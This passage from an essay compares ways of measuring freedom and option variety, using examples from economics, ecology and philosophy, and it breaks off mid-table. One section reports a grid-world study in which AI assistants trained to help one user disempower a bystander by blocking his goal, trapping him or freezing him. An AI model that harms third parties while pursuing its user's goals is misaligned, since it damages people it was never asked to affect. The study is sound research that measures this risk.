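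### Whether freedom is only redistributed

Hillel Steiner, whose formula compares the acts a person can perform with those that others prevent, concluded from such conflicts that a society can redistribute freedom but never change the total. In his view, being free to act means controlling the physical things and space the act requires, and when one person gains control of a thing, someone else loses it. If he is right, it makes no sense to urge a civilization to increase its total freedom, and the only question left is how to distribute it.

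Jeremy Bentham made a related point in 1782, in a passage that Sher quotes in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (2015). If your neighbour has tied you to a tree, the legislator can restore your liberty only by taking away your neighbour's liberty to tie you up. This shows that protecting one freedom requires restricting another, but not that the two are the same size, and Sher's own example suggests that they need not be.

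Sher compares owning a bicycle with sharing one. An owner can ride wherever she likes. Someone who shares a bicycle may find it gone, say, a third of the time, so she has a 2/3 chance of reaching each destination. It may be gone that often partly because people who expect to need it keep it in their rooms. If they took it only just before riding, she might find it missing only a sixth of the time.

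We can calculate this with Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, again with ζ = 2. Suppose the bicycle gives access to nine places and everyone can also stay at home. If one of two neighbours owns the bicycle, the owner has the equivalent of ten certain options and the other has one, for a total of 11. If they share it and each finds it missing a third of the time, each has 9 × (2/3)² + 1 = 5, for a total of 10. If they stop hoarding it, so that each finds it missing only a sixth of the time, each has 9 × (5/6)² + 1 = 7.25, for a total of 14.5. Under the same rule of common ownership, the bicycle therefore yields more or less freedom depending on how people behave.

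Steiner could correctly answer that control of the bicycle is conserved at every moment, because only one person can ride at a time. But people who ask what they will be able to do next week care about their chance of reaching a destination, which is not conserved.

Sher points out that Ann's options depend on what others choose, and their choices depend partly on what she will do. He deals with this circularity by predicting how everyone will behave under a given set of rules, then holding everyone's behavior except Ann's fixed and listing the outcomes she can still reach. That list depends on the predicted behavior as well as the laws. Sher also stresses that adding up different people's options requires a value judgment, even when freedom matters only for what people get out of it, because somebody has to decide how to weigh their interests against each other.

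The economist Prasanta Pattanaik, who helped prove the theorem about counting, showed in 1994 that ranking menus causes problems when one person's choice can alter another's menu. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) replaces menus with mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment. Here, mutual information is how much we learn about a person's outcome by learning her strategy, and Rommeswinkel adds it up across the players.

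Rommeswinkel's main example is the bus system of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. When a driver told a black passenger to give up her seat, she could yield or refuse, so a list of her options would show that she had a choice. But if she refused, the driver decided whether she kept her seat or went to jail and lost her job, and only a handful of women ever refused. Rommeswinkel's measure reflects both facts because it uses information about how people in each role behave.

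The measure distinguishes Cohen's two prisons without any reference to groups. Suppose each prisoner tries to leave with a probability of one half, and chance decides who gets through the first prison's door if several try. A prisoner who tries gets out about a fifth of the time. Her strategy carries about 0.11 bits of information about her outcome, so the total for the ten prisoners is about 1.1 bits. In the second prison, each prisoner has a full bit, so the total is 10.

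The result depends on people actually trying to leave, whereas Cohen stipulated that nobody leaves. If everybody is certain to stay, mutual information is zero in both prisons and the difference between them disappears. For the same reason, a country whose citizens all freely choose the same religion scores no better on religion than one whose government imposes it. In Sher's example, Ann is too loyal ever to criticize the government, but most people would still object if it took away her freedom to do so. Rommeswinkel aims to measure what an institution offers to people in a role, where varied behaviour is useful evidence of freedom. It is weaker evidence about a future in which people might agree. Rommeswinkel also leaves the partition of outcomes to the policy maker and openly treats it as a normative choice.

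### An assistant and a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated agents to show what can happen when a designer counts only one person's options. Its five-by-five grid worlds contain walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal cell, and a new goal appears whenever one of them succeeds. The assistant learns to help the user. In one version it maximizes the user's empowerment, measured as the mutual information between her next three actions and where they lead. In the other it infers her goal and helps her reach it. Neither version takes the bystander into account.

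The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They counted the assistant as having disempowered the bystander if it left him with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximized user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
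| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes harmed the bystander by staying on his goal for the rest of the episode. Others left him trapped in a corner because freeing him never helped the user. Assistants that could freeze him often did so when he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated his movements as noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to freeze him because it already modeled him as moving at random.

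So more ability did not always mean more harm, and the assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant could do the most. The percentages count any loss, however small. In three of the four conditions, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander no worse off in most layouts than one that acted at random. The worlds were tiny, the measure covered only three steps ahead, and the simulated people never adapted to what the assistant did. The study shows that helping one person can shrink another's options without anyone intending it, but not how often this will happen outside a grid world.

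Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally, in 110 layouts. The user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum raised his empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals significantly less often. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about whom to put first, and that the method becomes harder with many bystanders because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

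### People who do not exist yet

Most people whose options a civilization's plans affect have not been born, and nobody knows what they will want. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, argues that we can still work out what kinds of options they will need. He thinks people alive today hold the rights of future people in trust, much as parents hold certain rights for a child who cannot use them yet. Trustees should preserve those rights without exercising them, and so put off irreversible commitments where they can.

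The philosopher John O'Neill doubts that anyone can choose options for strangers neutrally. He argues that beyond basic needs, deciding what to pass on means deciding what a good life contains. We keep an ancient woodland because we value it, not to give our descendants the choice of pulping it. Mark Sagoff accepts this and sees no harm in it. He argues that future people will adapt to whatever we leave them, and may consider a gondola ride on an artificial river a wilderness experience if they know nothing else. He concludes that we should leave them what we know to be good and hope that they come to value it.

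Westeren answers both by appealing to diversity. Leaving later people many different things influences what they will want, but determines it much less than leaving them only artificial rivers would. He asks that a policy meet basic needs, leave enough meaningful options, suit a diverse range of ideas of the good life, avoid any attempt to fix what later people value, and steer them as little as possible towards what people value now. A generation may still close off options it thinks unjust, provided it leaves its successors tools for reversing the decision, such as robust democratic institutions.

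This is a sensible way to provide for strangers without knowing their aims. But to get a number from it, someone has to decide which options are meaningful and which ideas of the good life differ enough to need separate provision. Westeren, like Weiss, wants many options because we are uncertain about later values, and he leaves open whether having more options is good in itself.

The problem of who is on the list arises again with future people. Derek Parfit pointed out that a major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. A person born under Plan A cannot complain that Plan B would have left her more options, because under Plan B she would not exist. Westeren therefore assigns rights to whoever will occupy certain roles, not to particular individuals. Heitzig and Potham's measure, P, addresses the problem similarly through anonymity between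 people. Because P does not depend on who has which amount of power, it can be used to compare two populations with no members in common. This works well when the populations are the same size, but when their sizes differ and everyone has the same power in both, P ranks the smaller one higher.

Someone must also decide how much future people's options count relative to present people's. Westeren cites Maria Paola Ferretti's observation that giving future people more freedom means giving up some of our own. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining P over time includes an axiom they call "impatience", which makes power count for more when it comes earlier. If the discount factor were 0.98 a year, the term for a given level of P a century from now would have about 13% of the weight it has today. A planner at an electricity company might find that reasonable, but a trustee for future people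 would want a reason for weighting their options by date of birth.

The polity that humans and AIs share, M, raises the question of whether AIs' options should be counted at all. Finneron-Burns discusses this question in connection with extinction in *‘Humanity’*. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kind of moral agent we create. Finneron-Burns disagrees with them because she thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, partly because people feel kinship with their own kind. On her view, machines that replaced us would not continue humanity even if they could do everything we can.

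A future with many capable AIs and few humans might keep "humanity's options" open under Bostrom's or Ord's usage. Under hers, the AIs' options would count only to the extent that humans could use them. The choice between these usages would change M's score under every rule in the first table. Adding a million AIs with a few options each would raise all three totals and lower P.

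## Counting variety instead of number

No matter whose options we count, near-duplicates inflate the total. Splitting one future into many variants can reverse almost any ranking by number, and Carter's equal units of space and time do not reliably prevent this. Another remedy is to measure variety, so that a red car adds little to a menu that already has a blue one, and a train adds much more. Economists have proposed such measures for freedom of choice and for wildlife conservation, and ecologists have developed their own. All of these measures require someone to specify how similar the options are.

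### Groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu never recommended the plain count of options that their 1990 theorem singled out. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) explains that they found this measure so naive that they thought one of their axioms had to be rejected, and they suspected the independence axiom.

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, proposed counting groups of similar options instead. We first judge whether the options in each pair are similar. We then sort the menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to each other. A red car, a blue car and a train make two groups. If the three democracies are all similar and nothing else is, Plan A has three groups and Plan B has four.

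This rule handles chains of small differences, which Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart did not. Take the series of democracies whose parliaments range from 300 seats to 600, and call two of them similar if they differ by at most 50 seats. Neighbours are always similar and the two ends are not, but we can still sort the series into six groups. The number of groups depends on the cut-off, though, and a cut-off of 100 seats gives only three. The count for plan A also depends on which outcomes we call similar. If D2 is similar to both D1 and D3, but D1 and D3 are not similar to each other, A has four groups and ties with B.

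Van Hees objects that the rule ignores degrees of difference. A train has far more in common with a bus than with a glass of wine, but if we judge all three dissimilar, then under the rule the train and the bus offer as much choice as the train and the wine.

### Adding up distances

In *On Diversity*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1991) treats difference as a matter of degree. He starts from a distance between every pair of items and builds up the value of a collection one item at a time. Each new item adds its distance from the nearest item already there. Suppose the democracies are 1 unit from each other, all other pairs of futures are 4 units apart, and the first future on any menu is worth 4. Plan A is worth 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 14, and Plan B is worth 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16.

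With other distances, the total can depend on the order in which we add the futures. Suppose D1 and the agrarian world G are 4 units apart, and the confederation C is 2 units from each. Adding them in the order D1, C, G gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, but the order D1, G, C gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Weitzman proved that the total is the same in every order only if, among any three items, the two largest distances are equal.

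Distances on a family tree have this property when we measure them by how long ago two branches separated. The method therefore suits species, and Weitzman applied it to crane conservation in *What to preserve* (1993). Possible futures also form a tree, since any two share a past until they diverge. We could measure the distance between two futures by how early they diverge, without judging what is good or important.

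The results would be poor, though. If a founding assembly chooses among all seven futures on a single day, they are all equally far apart, so the measure reduces to the plain count. A democracy that collapses into dictatorship in its last decade would also count as nearly the same future as one that survives.

### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight, and the diversity of a menu is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

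v(S) = the sum of λ_A over every attribute A that some member of S has

where λ_A is the weight of A and is never negative. An attribute counts once, however many members share it. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so a collection with both gets the weight of "mammal" only once, but replacing the rhinoceros with a shark adds the weight of "fish".

For the two plans, suppose each broad type of society has a weight of 3 and each particular democratic constitution has a weight of 1.

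| Attribute | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Polity shared with AIs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Confederation of cultures | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agrarian world | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Constitution of D1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitution of D2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constitution of D3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 13 |

Plan B leads by 13 to 12. If we raise the weight of each constitution to 2, Plan A leads by 15 to 14. Plan A leads whenever a constitution has more than half the weight of a broad type. A constitutional lawyer may well give a constitution that much weight, though a farmer may not.

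Measuring variety does not exclude bad futures. The dictatorship accounts for 3 of Plan A's 12 points because nothing else on either menu is like it. A world of universal agony would probably score well for the same reason.

Because shared attributes count only once, an option never adds more to a large menu than to a smaller menu inside it. In a plain count, every option adds one. In their survey chapter *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe show that their measure gives the same results as Weitzman's step-by-step method when the attributes are nested, as "mammal" is within "vertebrate". Adding the attribute "lives in the ocean" breaks the nesting, because whales share it with sharks.

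Someone has to provide the weights. Seven futures allow 127 possible attributes, one for each group of one or more futures. If distances were enough, we would need at most 42 numbers, one for each ordered pair of futures, which is why many people prefer to work with distances.

### Where distances fail

Distances can miss something important even when they are consistent. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example that we can translate into four yes-or-no questions about a society: whether it has a world government, whether it holds elections, whether it has settled other planets, and whether AIs share power.

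Suppose a menu has three futures: one where the answer to every question is no, one with settled planets and AIs in power, and one with a world government and settled planets. Any two of them differ on exactly two questions. We can add either a future with elections and settled planets, or one with a world government and AIs in power. Both differ from each of the original three on exactly two questions, so the two enlarged menus have identical distances, even though only one includes a society that holds elections.

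Van Hees found a deeper difficulty when he tried to repair the original counting theorem. He kept the axiom that all single-option menus tie and replaced independence with a rule about distance. If two menus tie, adding the same option to both puts the menu further from that option ahead. If one menu is already ahead, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. Van Hees first measured an option's distance from a menu as its distance from the nearest item on the menu, as Weitzman does.

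These conditions contradict each other with as few as four evenly spaced options, such as holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks:

1. The menus {1} and {4} tie. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}.
2. Two weeks is one week from the nearest holiday on each of those menus, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
3. If we start again from {1} and {4} but add two weeks first, {2, 4} beats {1, 2}.
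4. Adding three weeks to both then gives the opposite result, that {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

Measuring to the furthest item leads to a similar contradiction. So does mixing the nearest and furthest distances, under a slightly stronger rule and with five options. Using the average distance avoids these contradictions but gives near-duplicates too much credit. Suppose a traveller can take a holiday of ten days or thirty. A twenty-day holiday is on average ten days from those two, while a nine-day holiday is on average eleven days from them. The nine-day holiday would therefore count as adding more choice, although it is almost the same as the ten-day one. Using the sum of the distances has the same problem.

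Other economists have proposed a simpler measure based only on the two most different options on a menu. Van Hees points out that, by this measure, people who may express only extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. The economist Marlies Ahlert, who proposed a related measure, accepts this because she thinks freedom of speech depends mainly on which extremes are permitted. But on her view, a country that bans only far-right opinions gives its citizens less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes, which I find very hard to believe.

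Van Hees leaves open the possibility of measuring variety, and he names Nehring and Puppe's theory as one that avoids his results. The holiday example shows how. Suppose each of the ten unbroken ranges of lengths, such as "two to three weeks", is an attribute with a weight of 1. The menu {1, 3} has a member in eight of these ranges, and {3, 4} has one in seven. Adding the two-week holiday brings both to nine, so it adds less to {1, 3}, where it lies between two holidays already on the menu. Its distance from the nearest holiday does not show this difference, because that distance is one week for both menus.

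Van Hees's argument also assumes that variety matters to freedom in its own right. He notes that Carter disputes this, but he sets the disagreement aside.

### An effective number of futures

For decades, most ecologists summarized a habitat's variety in a single figure, calculated as if different species had nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold object in *Measuring diversity* that the usual indices give six species of barnacle the same diversity as six dramatically different species. Their alternative uses each species' share of the community, p, and the similarity between each pair of species, Z, which ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

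They first work out how ordinary each species is, which is the average similarity between it and a randomly chosen member of the community. For species i this is

(Zp)_i = the sum of Z_ij p_j over every species j.

Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness of the community's members. A parameter q determines what kind of average to take:

D = [the sum of p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1)]^(1/(1−q))

Rare kinds count most at q = 0 and count less as q rises. In the limit of very large q, only the most ordinary kind matters. At q = 1 the formula is undefined, so Leinster and Cobbold use the value it approaches as q nears 1. The result is an effective number, so a community that scores 18.2 is slightly more diverse than one with 18 equally common species that have nothing in common.

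Futures on a menu have no natural shares, so we can start by giving them equal ones. If no two futures on Plan B have anything in common, B scores 4 at every q. On Plan A, let s be the similarity between any two of the three democracies, and let the similarity between every other pair be 0. Each democracy then has an ordinariness of (1 + 2s)/5, and T and M each have an ordinariness of 1/5. Plan A therefore scores 2 + 3/(1 + 2s) at q = 0 and 25/(5 + 6s) at q = 2.

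| q | A's score, s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | A beats B when s is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.14 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.09 | 3.30 | 2.59 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.03 | 3.13 | 2.27 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 5 | 3.57 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.125 |

The plain count is the case where s = 0. Counting therefore also involves a judgment about similarity, because it assumes that three democracies have no more in common with each other than a democracy has with a dictatorship.

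The choice of q can also change a ranking. In Leinster and Cobbold's data from a Caribbean coral reef, surveyors found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996, but the remaining species were more evenly balanced. The reef had become less diverse for q below about 0.3 and more diverse for any higher value. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, argue that no value of q is right or wrong and that choosing one is a normative commitment. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what the parameter represents or why an assessor should prefer one value to another.

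The column for s = 1, where the three democracies are identical, shows a more awkward result. Plan A really offers three futures, but at q = 2 it scores only 2.27, because listing democracy three times gives it three-fifths of the total share and uneven shares lower the score. Adding a copy of an option can therefore lower the score, which violates the containment rule. A lower score is reasonable for a meadow that one kind of grass is taking over, but not for a menu, because an extra copy of an option doesn't reduce anyone's choice.

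In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015), Leinster and the mathematician Mark Meckes asked which shares make a given list of species as diverse as possible. They proved that the same shares are best at every q, and that the maximum score is also the same at every q. This suggests a way to avoid choosing q.

We can therefore score a menu by the highest diversity that any choice of shares would give it. Plan A then scores 2 + 3/(1 + 2s) whatever the value of q, and it beats Plan B only if s is below 0.25. Adding options can no longer lower the score, since we can give them a share of zero.

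Some options will then add nothing to the score, because, as Leinster and Meckes point out, the most diverse mixture can leave a species out entirely. Suppose D1 and the agrarian world G have nothing in common, and the confederation C has a similarity of 0.6 to each. D1 and G together score 2, and adding C leaves the score at 2. People who would love a compromise between D1 and G might still think that C adds to their choice.

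### What happens when someone splits a future

Suppose a historian divides the confederation in Plan B into 1,000 variants, according to the exact borders between its cultures. By the plain count, B rises from 4 futures to 1,003. If each pair of variants has a similarity of 0.99, B's effective number with the best shares rises only from 4 to about 4.01. However many variants she adds, together they contribute at most 1/0.99.

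The protection also applies to real classifications. Leinster and Cobbold imagine a community of three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, in which biologists discover that the most common species is really two equally common species. Diversity in the limit of large q doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if we treat the two as unrelated, but rises only to 1.75 if we give them a similarity of 0.9.

Nehring and Puppe's measure gives weaker protection. If each of the historian's variants has its own attribute with a weight of 0.01, together they add 10 points to Plan B, more than three broad types of society contribute. To prevent this, she would have to divide a fixed weight among the variants instead of adding weight for each new one.

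Counting variety is an improvement because it protects against inflating the total by splitting one option into several similar ones. Small errors in judging similarity also produce only small errors in the total. But a critic can now dispute the similarity judgments instead of the list of options.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The information theorist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting the properties two things share cannot measure similarity neutrally if every possible property counts equally. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

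We can see why with three futures, D1, D2 and the dictatorship T. If we count every subset of the three as a property, there are eight properties, including one that none of the futures has and one that all three have. D1 and D2 share two properties, the one that only they have and the one that all three have. The same is true of D1 and T, and of D2 and T, so every pair is equally alike.

If we give all 127 possible attributes of the seven futures a weight of 1 in Nehring and Puppe's formula, Plan A scores 124, because it lacks only the three attributes that belong exclusively to C, to G or to both. Plan B scores 120, because it lacks the seven that belong exclusively to some combination of D2, D3 and T. With equal weights, a menu's score depends only on how many futures it contains, so measuring variety without favouring any attribute ranks menus by number again.

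A natural reply is that "is either D1 or T" is not a genuine property. Nehring and Puppe agree that some attributes are artificial. They accept "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" but reject "is a mammal or lives in the ocean". Nehring proposes that whenever two things have a relevant attribute, anything between them should have it too. For animals ordered by weight, this allows "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" and excludes "weighs an odd number of grams".

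This works well when there is an obvious scale, such as weight. But there is no such scale from an agrarian world to a polity shared with AIs, so we would first have to decide what lies between them. In Nehring's general theory, one thing lies between two others if it has every relevant attribute that those two share. The proposal can help organize a list of relevant attributes, but we have to start with some attributes or judgments of similarity.

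The philosopher Nelson Goodman came to the same conclusion as Watanabe in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He argued that saying two things are similar tells us very little until we say in what respect. At an airport, a spectator may group suitcases by colour and shape, while a pilot cares about their weight and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going, and none of them is mistaken. Goodman thought that counting only important properties would not settle the matter, because importance shifts with context and interest.

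### Similarities that people agree on

Goodman showed that similarity depends on the respects we choose, but he did not show that we choose them at random. For example, someone in a jungle who classifies a new tiger with other tigers is more likely to survive. Nearly everyone thinks a red car is more like a blue car than like a train, and for most travellers a measure of variety needs no more information than that.

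Biologists can often measure similarity. Leinster and Cobbold compared the gut microbes of a lean child and an overweight mother. When they treated every kind of microbe as unrelated, which gut was more diverse depended on the parameter q. When they used genetic similarities, the child's was more diverse at every value of q, so they didn't have to choose one to rank the two.

Even rough judgments of similarity can be enough to rank two communities by diversity. Leinster and Cobbold also discuss butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. If the species are treated as unrelated, the canopy has an effective number of 3.7 at q = 2 and the understorey 3.2. But 72% of the canopy's butterflies belong to a single genus, against 41% in the understorey. Giving two species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5 lowers the canopy's figure to 2.4 and the understorey's to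 2.8. Leinster and Cobbold admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but any similarity above about 0.2 would have put the understorey ahead, and biologists who disagree about the exact value could easily agree that it is higher than that.

Measured similarities still depend on what the researcher wants to know. Strains of the malaria parasite are nearly identical when compared by their whole genomes. Someone studying how the parasite provokes the immune system would compare only the relevant part of the genome, where the strains differ much more. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes this family of measures as "almost completely neutral" about what similarity means, because the user decides what counts as similar. Leinster and Cobbold accept that this makes diversity subjective, and consider the flexibility an advantage.

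An ecologist can report both genetic and functional diversity, but people choosing between two plans have to agree on which similarities matter, and they may be unable to if they disagree about the good life. Suppose everyone accepts a similarity of 0.5 between the democracies, so that Plan A scores 3.5. The traditionalist thinks the confederation of cultures and the agrarian world have nothing in common, so he gives Plan B a 4 and concludes that it leaves more choice. The enthusiast for space settlement sees both of those futures as ways of staying at home. If she puts their similarity at 0.6, Plan B scores 2 + 2/1.6 = 3.25, which is less than Plan A.

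## Agreement across many preferences and many metrics

The traditionalist and the enthusiast for space settlement rank the two plans differently because they disagree about which futures are alike. We could leave that disagreement unsettled and assert only what both accept. We would then say that one menu leaves more choice than another only if many different standards ranked it higher, and we would make no claim where the standards conflicted.

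### How opposed tastes can agree

Foster calls his ranking of this kind effective freedom. It starts from a set of admissible preferences, the rankings of the options that we have agreed to take into account. Menu V offers at least as much effective freedom as menu W if V's best option is at least as good as W's under every admissible preference. V offers more if its best option is also better under at least one of them. If some preferences favour V and others favour W, the menus are non-comparable. Unlike Arrow's measure, effective freedom needs no probabilities.

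Foster illustrates it with Kamala, the fan of Bollywood films whose taste switches between dancing and fighting. From best to worst, she ranks four films w, x, y, z in a dancing mood and z, y, x, w in a fighting mood, so her two rankings disagree about every pair of films. Suppose one cinema is showing w and z, and another is showing x and y. She would choose the first cinema in either mood, for w when she wants dancing and for z when she wants fighting. Her rankings agree that {w, z} is better than {x, y} because she needs only one good film on the menu in each mood, and it can be a different film.

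The example works because Kamala will know her mood when she picks a film, and only she has to watch it. If she went with a friend in the opposite mood, they would have to watch the same film. Film w is worth 5 in one mood and −5 in the other, while y is worth 0 in both, so the two of them might prefer a cinema showing only y to one showing w and z. Effective freedom gives the opposite ranking. When we apply it to a civilization, the admissible preferences should therefore represent what later people as a whole may come to want. They can represent rival groups who will have to live in the same future only if we also settle how those groups will choose.

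In lectures published in 2002, Sen proposed a stricter ranking that compares menus only after finding what the admissible preferences agree on about single options. V ranks at least as high as W only if some option on V is at least as good as everything on W under every admissible preference. This ranking cannot compare {w, z} with {x, y}, since neither w nor z suits both moods. It cannot even compare the menu "great, terrific, wonderful" with itself if people disagree about which of the three is best, so it does not respect containment.

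Sen defends the stricter test as suited to someone who has to choose both a menu and an option before learning what she wants. A cautious Kamala might then be glad to have y on the menu, because it could never disappoint her as badly as w or z. Foster finds this argument somewhat less compelling than the one for his own ranking, since Sen doesn't fully specify how the person would choose. Sen's ranking would suit founders who had to fix a permanent future now, but advocates of optionality want later people to decide after they have learned more, which is closer to the timing behind effective freedom.

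### Plans A and B without a count

Suppose every admissible preference ties the three democracies and puts the permanent dictatorship last. Of the futures that only Plan A keeps, D2 and D3 are no better than D1, which Plan B also keeps, and T is worse than everything else. Plan B's best future is therefore at least as good as Plan A's under every admissible preference. If at least one preference puts the confederation or the agrarian world first, Plan B offers more effective freedom.

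Plan B still leads if someone prefers democracy D2 to democracy D1, as long as she likes something else on Plan B at least as much as D2. It also keeps its lead if a historian splits the confederation into a thousand variants that nobody ranks differently, because the best future on each plan is as good as before. But Sen's ranking would leave the plans non-comparable if some people preferred D1 to M, others preferred M to D1, and neither C nor G suited everybody.

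Plan B loses its lead if we include one preference that ranks D2 first. Plan A is better under that preference and Plan B is better under those that favour the confederation, so the plans are then non-comparable. Including a single preference that ranks T first has the same effect, however many preferences favour Plan B.

Foster offers a way to rank such pairs. A menu covers a future if, under every admissible preference, it contains something at least as good as that future. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when it covers everything the other covers. When neither menu covers everything the other does, we can count how many futures each covers. The table assumes that one admissible preference ranks C first and another ranks G first.

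| Admissible preferences | Effective freedom | Futures Plan A covers | Futures Plan B covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies tied, dictatorship last | B ahead | 5 | 7 |
| Also one that puts D2 first | Non-comparable | 5 | 6 |
| Also one that puts D3 first | Non-comparable | 5 | 5 |
| Also one that puts T first | Non-comparable | 5 | 4 |

The last row is the plain count again. It never contradicts effective freedom and always gives an answer, but it brings back the problem of individuation. If the list includes the historian's thousand variants of the confederation, Plan B's count rises by 999 while Plan A's stays the same.

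### Which preferences to admit

The answer now depends on whether any admissible preference ranks D2 or T first. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, proposed admitting the preferences a reasonable person might have, which is also the usual remedy for adaptive preferences.

Costella groups the ways economists have interpreted "reasonable". Some interpretations rely on an objective account of what it is reasonable to want. Others use the preferences a person could hold in the future, those of her social group, or those held by a large enough share of society.

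Each is difficult to apply to a civilization. An objective account requires a theory of the good, and the traditionalist and the enthusiast disagree about that. If we admit whatever people could come to want over several centuries, we may have to admit almost everything. A minimum share is easier to apply, because a survey could supply the figures, but somebody has to set the minimum. If 3% of people rank the dictatorship first, a minimum of 5% leaves Plan B ahead, while a minimum of 1% makes the plans non-comparable. A survey also leaves out people who are not yet born.

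Effective freedom does limit how far such choices can distort the result. If V is strictly ahead of W, admitting more preferences can make the two non-comparable and removing preferences can produce a tie, but neither change can put W ahead. So if one person admits all the preferences another admits and more, the two will never rank a pair of menus in opposite ways.

Two auditors can rank the plans in opposite orders if each excludes preferences that the other admits. Suppose one auditor excludes everyone who puts D2, D3 or T first, and another excludes everyone who puts C or G first. The first auditor ranks Plan B higher, and the second ranks Plan A higher if she admits someone who puts D2 first. They could try to settle the disagreement by admitting every preference that either of them accepts, but they would then find the plans non-comparable. This procedure is fairly impartial because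 neither auditor can impose a ranking on the other, but it often produces no ranking.

### What wide agreement costs

With a single admissible preference, effective freedom ranks every pair of menus by their best options. As we admit more preferences, the ranking becomes less complete. If we admit every logically possible preference, menu V offers at least as much as menu W only if V contains every option on W, because somebody could like a missing option best.

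We can measure this loss in a small case. Five options form 31 menus and 465 pairs of different menus. Foster reports figures for two rankings that use a single strict preference but require agreement on more than the best option. The first ranks menu V at least as high as menu W if V's best option is at least as good and V has at least as many options, and it leaves about 10% of comparisons undecided. The second, which Sen proposed in 1991, compares the best option on each menu, then the second best, and so on, and it leaves about 15% undecided.

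| Ranking of menus drawn from five options | Pairs left undecided |
|---|---|
| Best option, one preference | 0% |
| Best option and number of options, one preference | about 10% |
| Best, second best and so on, one preference | about 15% |
| Effective freedom, two exactly opposite preferences | 24% |
| Effective freedom, all possible preferences (containment) | 61% |

The rankings behind Foster's two encouraging figures assume that everyone agrees on which options are better, and leave undecided how to trade quality against number. The last two rows, which follow from simple counting, show what happens when people disagree about the options themselves. Two people with exactly opposite tastes still agree on a surprisingly large share of the pairs, about three-quarters. When every possible taste is included, agreement falls to 39%. Longer lists make this worse, since containment leaves 76%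 of pairs undecided for the seven futures in our example and more than 99% for a list of twenty.

### When one menu contains another

Suppose Plan B+ keeps everything on Plan B's menu and adds D2. Merging futures can leave B+ tied with Plan B but cannot put it behind, and the same is true of any menu that contains another.

Splitting an option into more specific versions is riskier. Suppose we divide D1 into a version with a strong central government and a version with strong regions. If both plans keep both versions, B+ still contains every option in Plan B. But preparing for D2 might require a central treasury that rules out strong regions. B+ then keeps only the centralized version of D1, while Plan B still has the regional one, so each plan has an option the other lacks. We couldn't see this difference when both versions were labeled "D1". Anyone who claims that a policy has only added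 options has to check that the old ones survive in every detail people might care about.

Containment works best for pure losses. If a country burns the only copy of an archive, every option it has afterwards was also available before, and people with quite different values can agree that its menu of options has shrunk. Most large decisions close some futures and open others, so containment cannot rank the results.

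Even when one menu contains every option in another, this shows only that the larger menu has more options. Adding the permanent dictatorship to Plan B produces a menu that contains Plan B, but that is no reason to welcome the addition.

### How often a change of weights reverses a ranking

Economists have used indices that rank countries to measure how many comparisons remain when agreement is required. The best known is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index. It was originally the equally weighted average of a country's scores for health, education and income.

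Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison between two countries fully robust if no choice of weights reverses it. This happens exactly when the leading country does at least as well on every component, because if it trails on one, giving that component all the weight puts the other country ahead.

In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 points and Ireland led Canada by the same margin, but the published scores did not show that only Ireland's lead depended on the weights. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no weights could reverse its lead. Ireland was behind Canada on health, and moving 0.05 of the weight from each of the other two components to health was enough to put Canada ahead.

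| Index | Components | Comparisons that no weights reverse |
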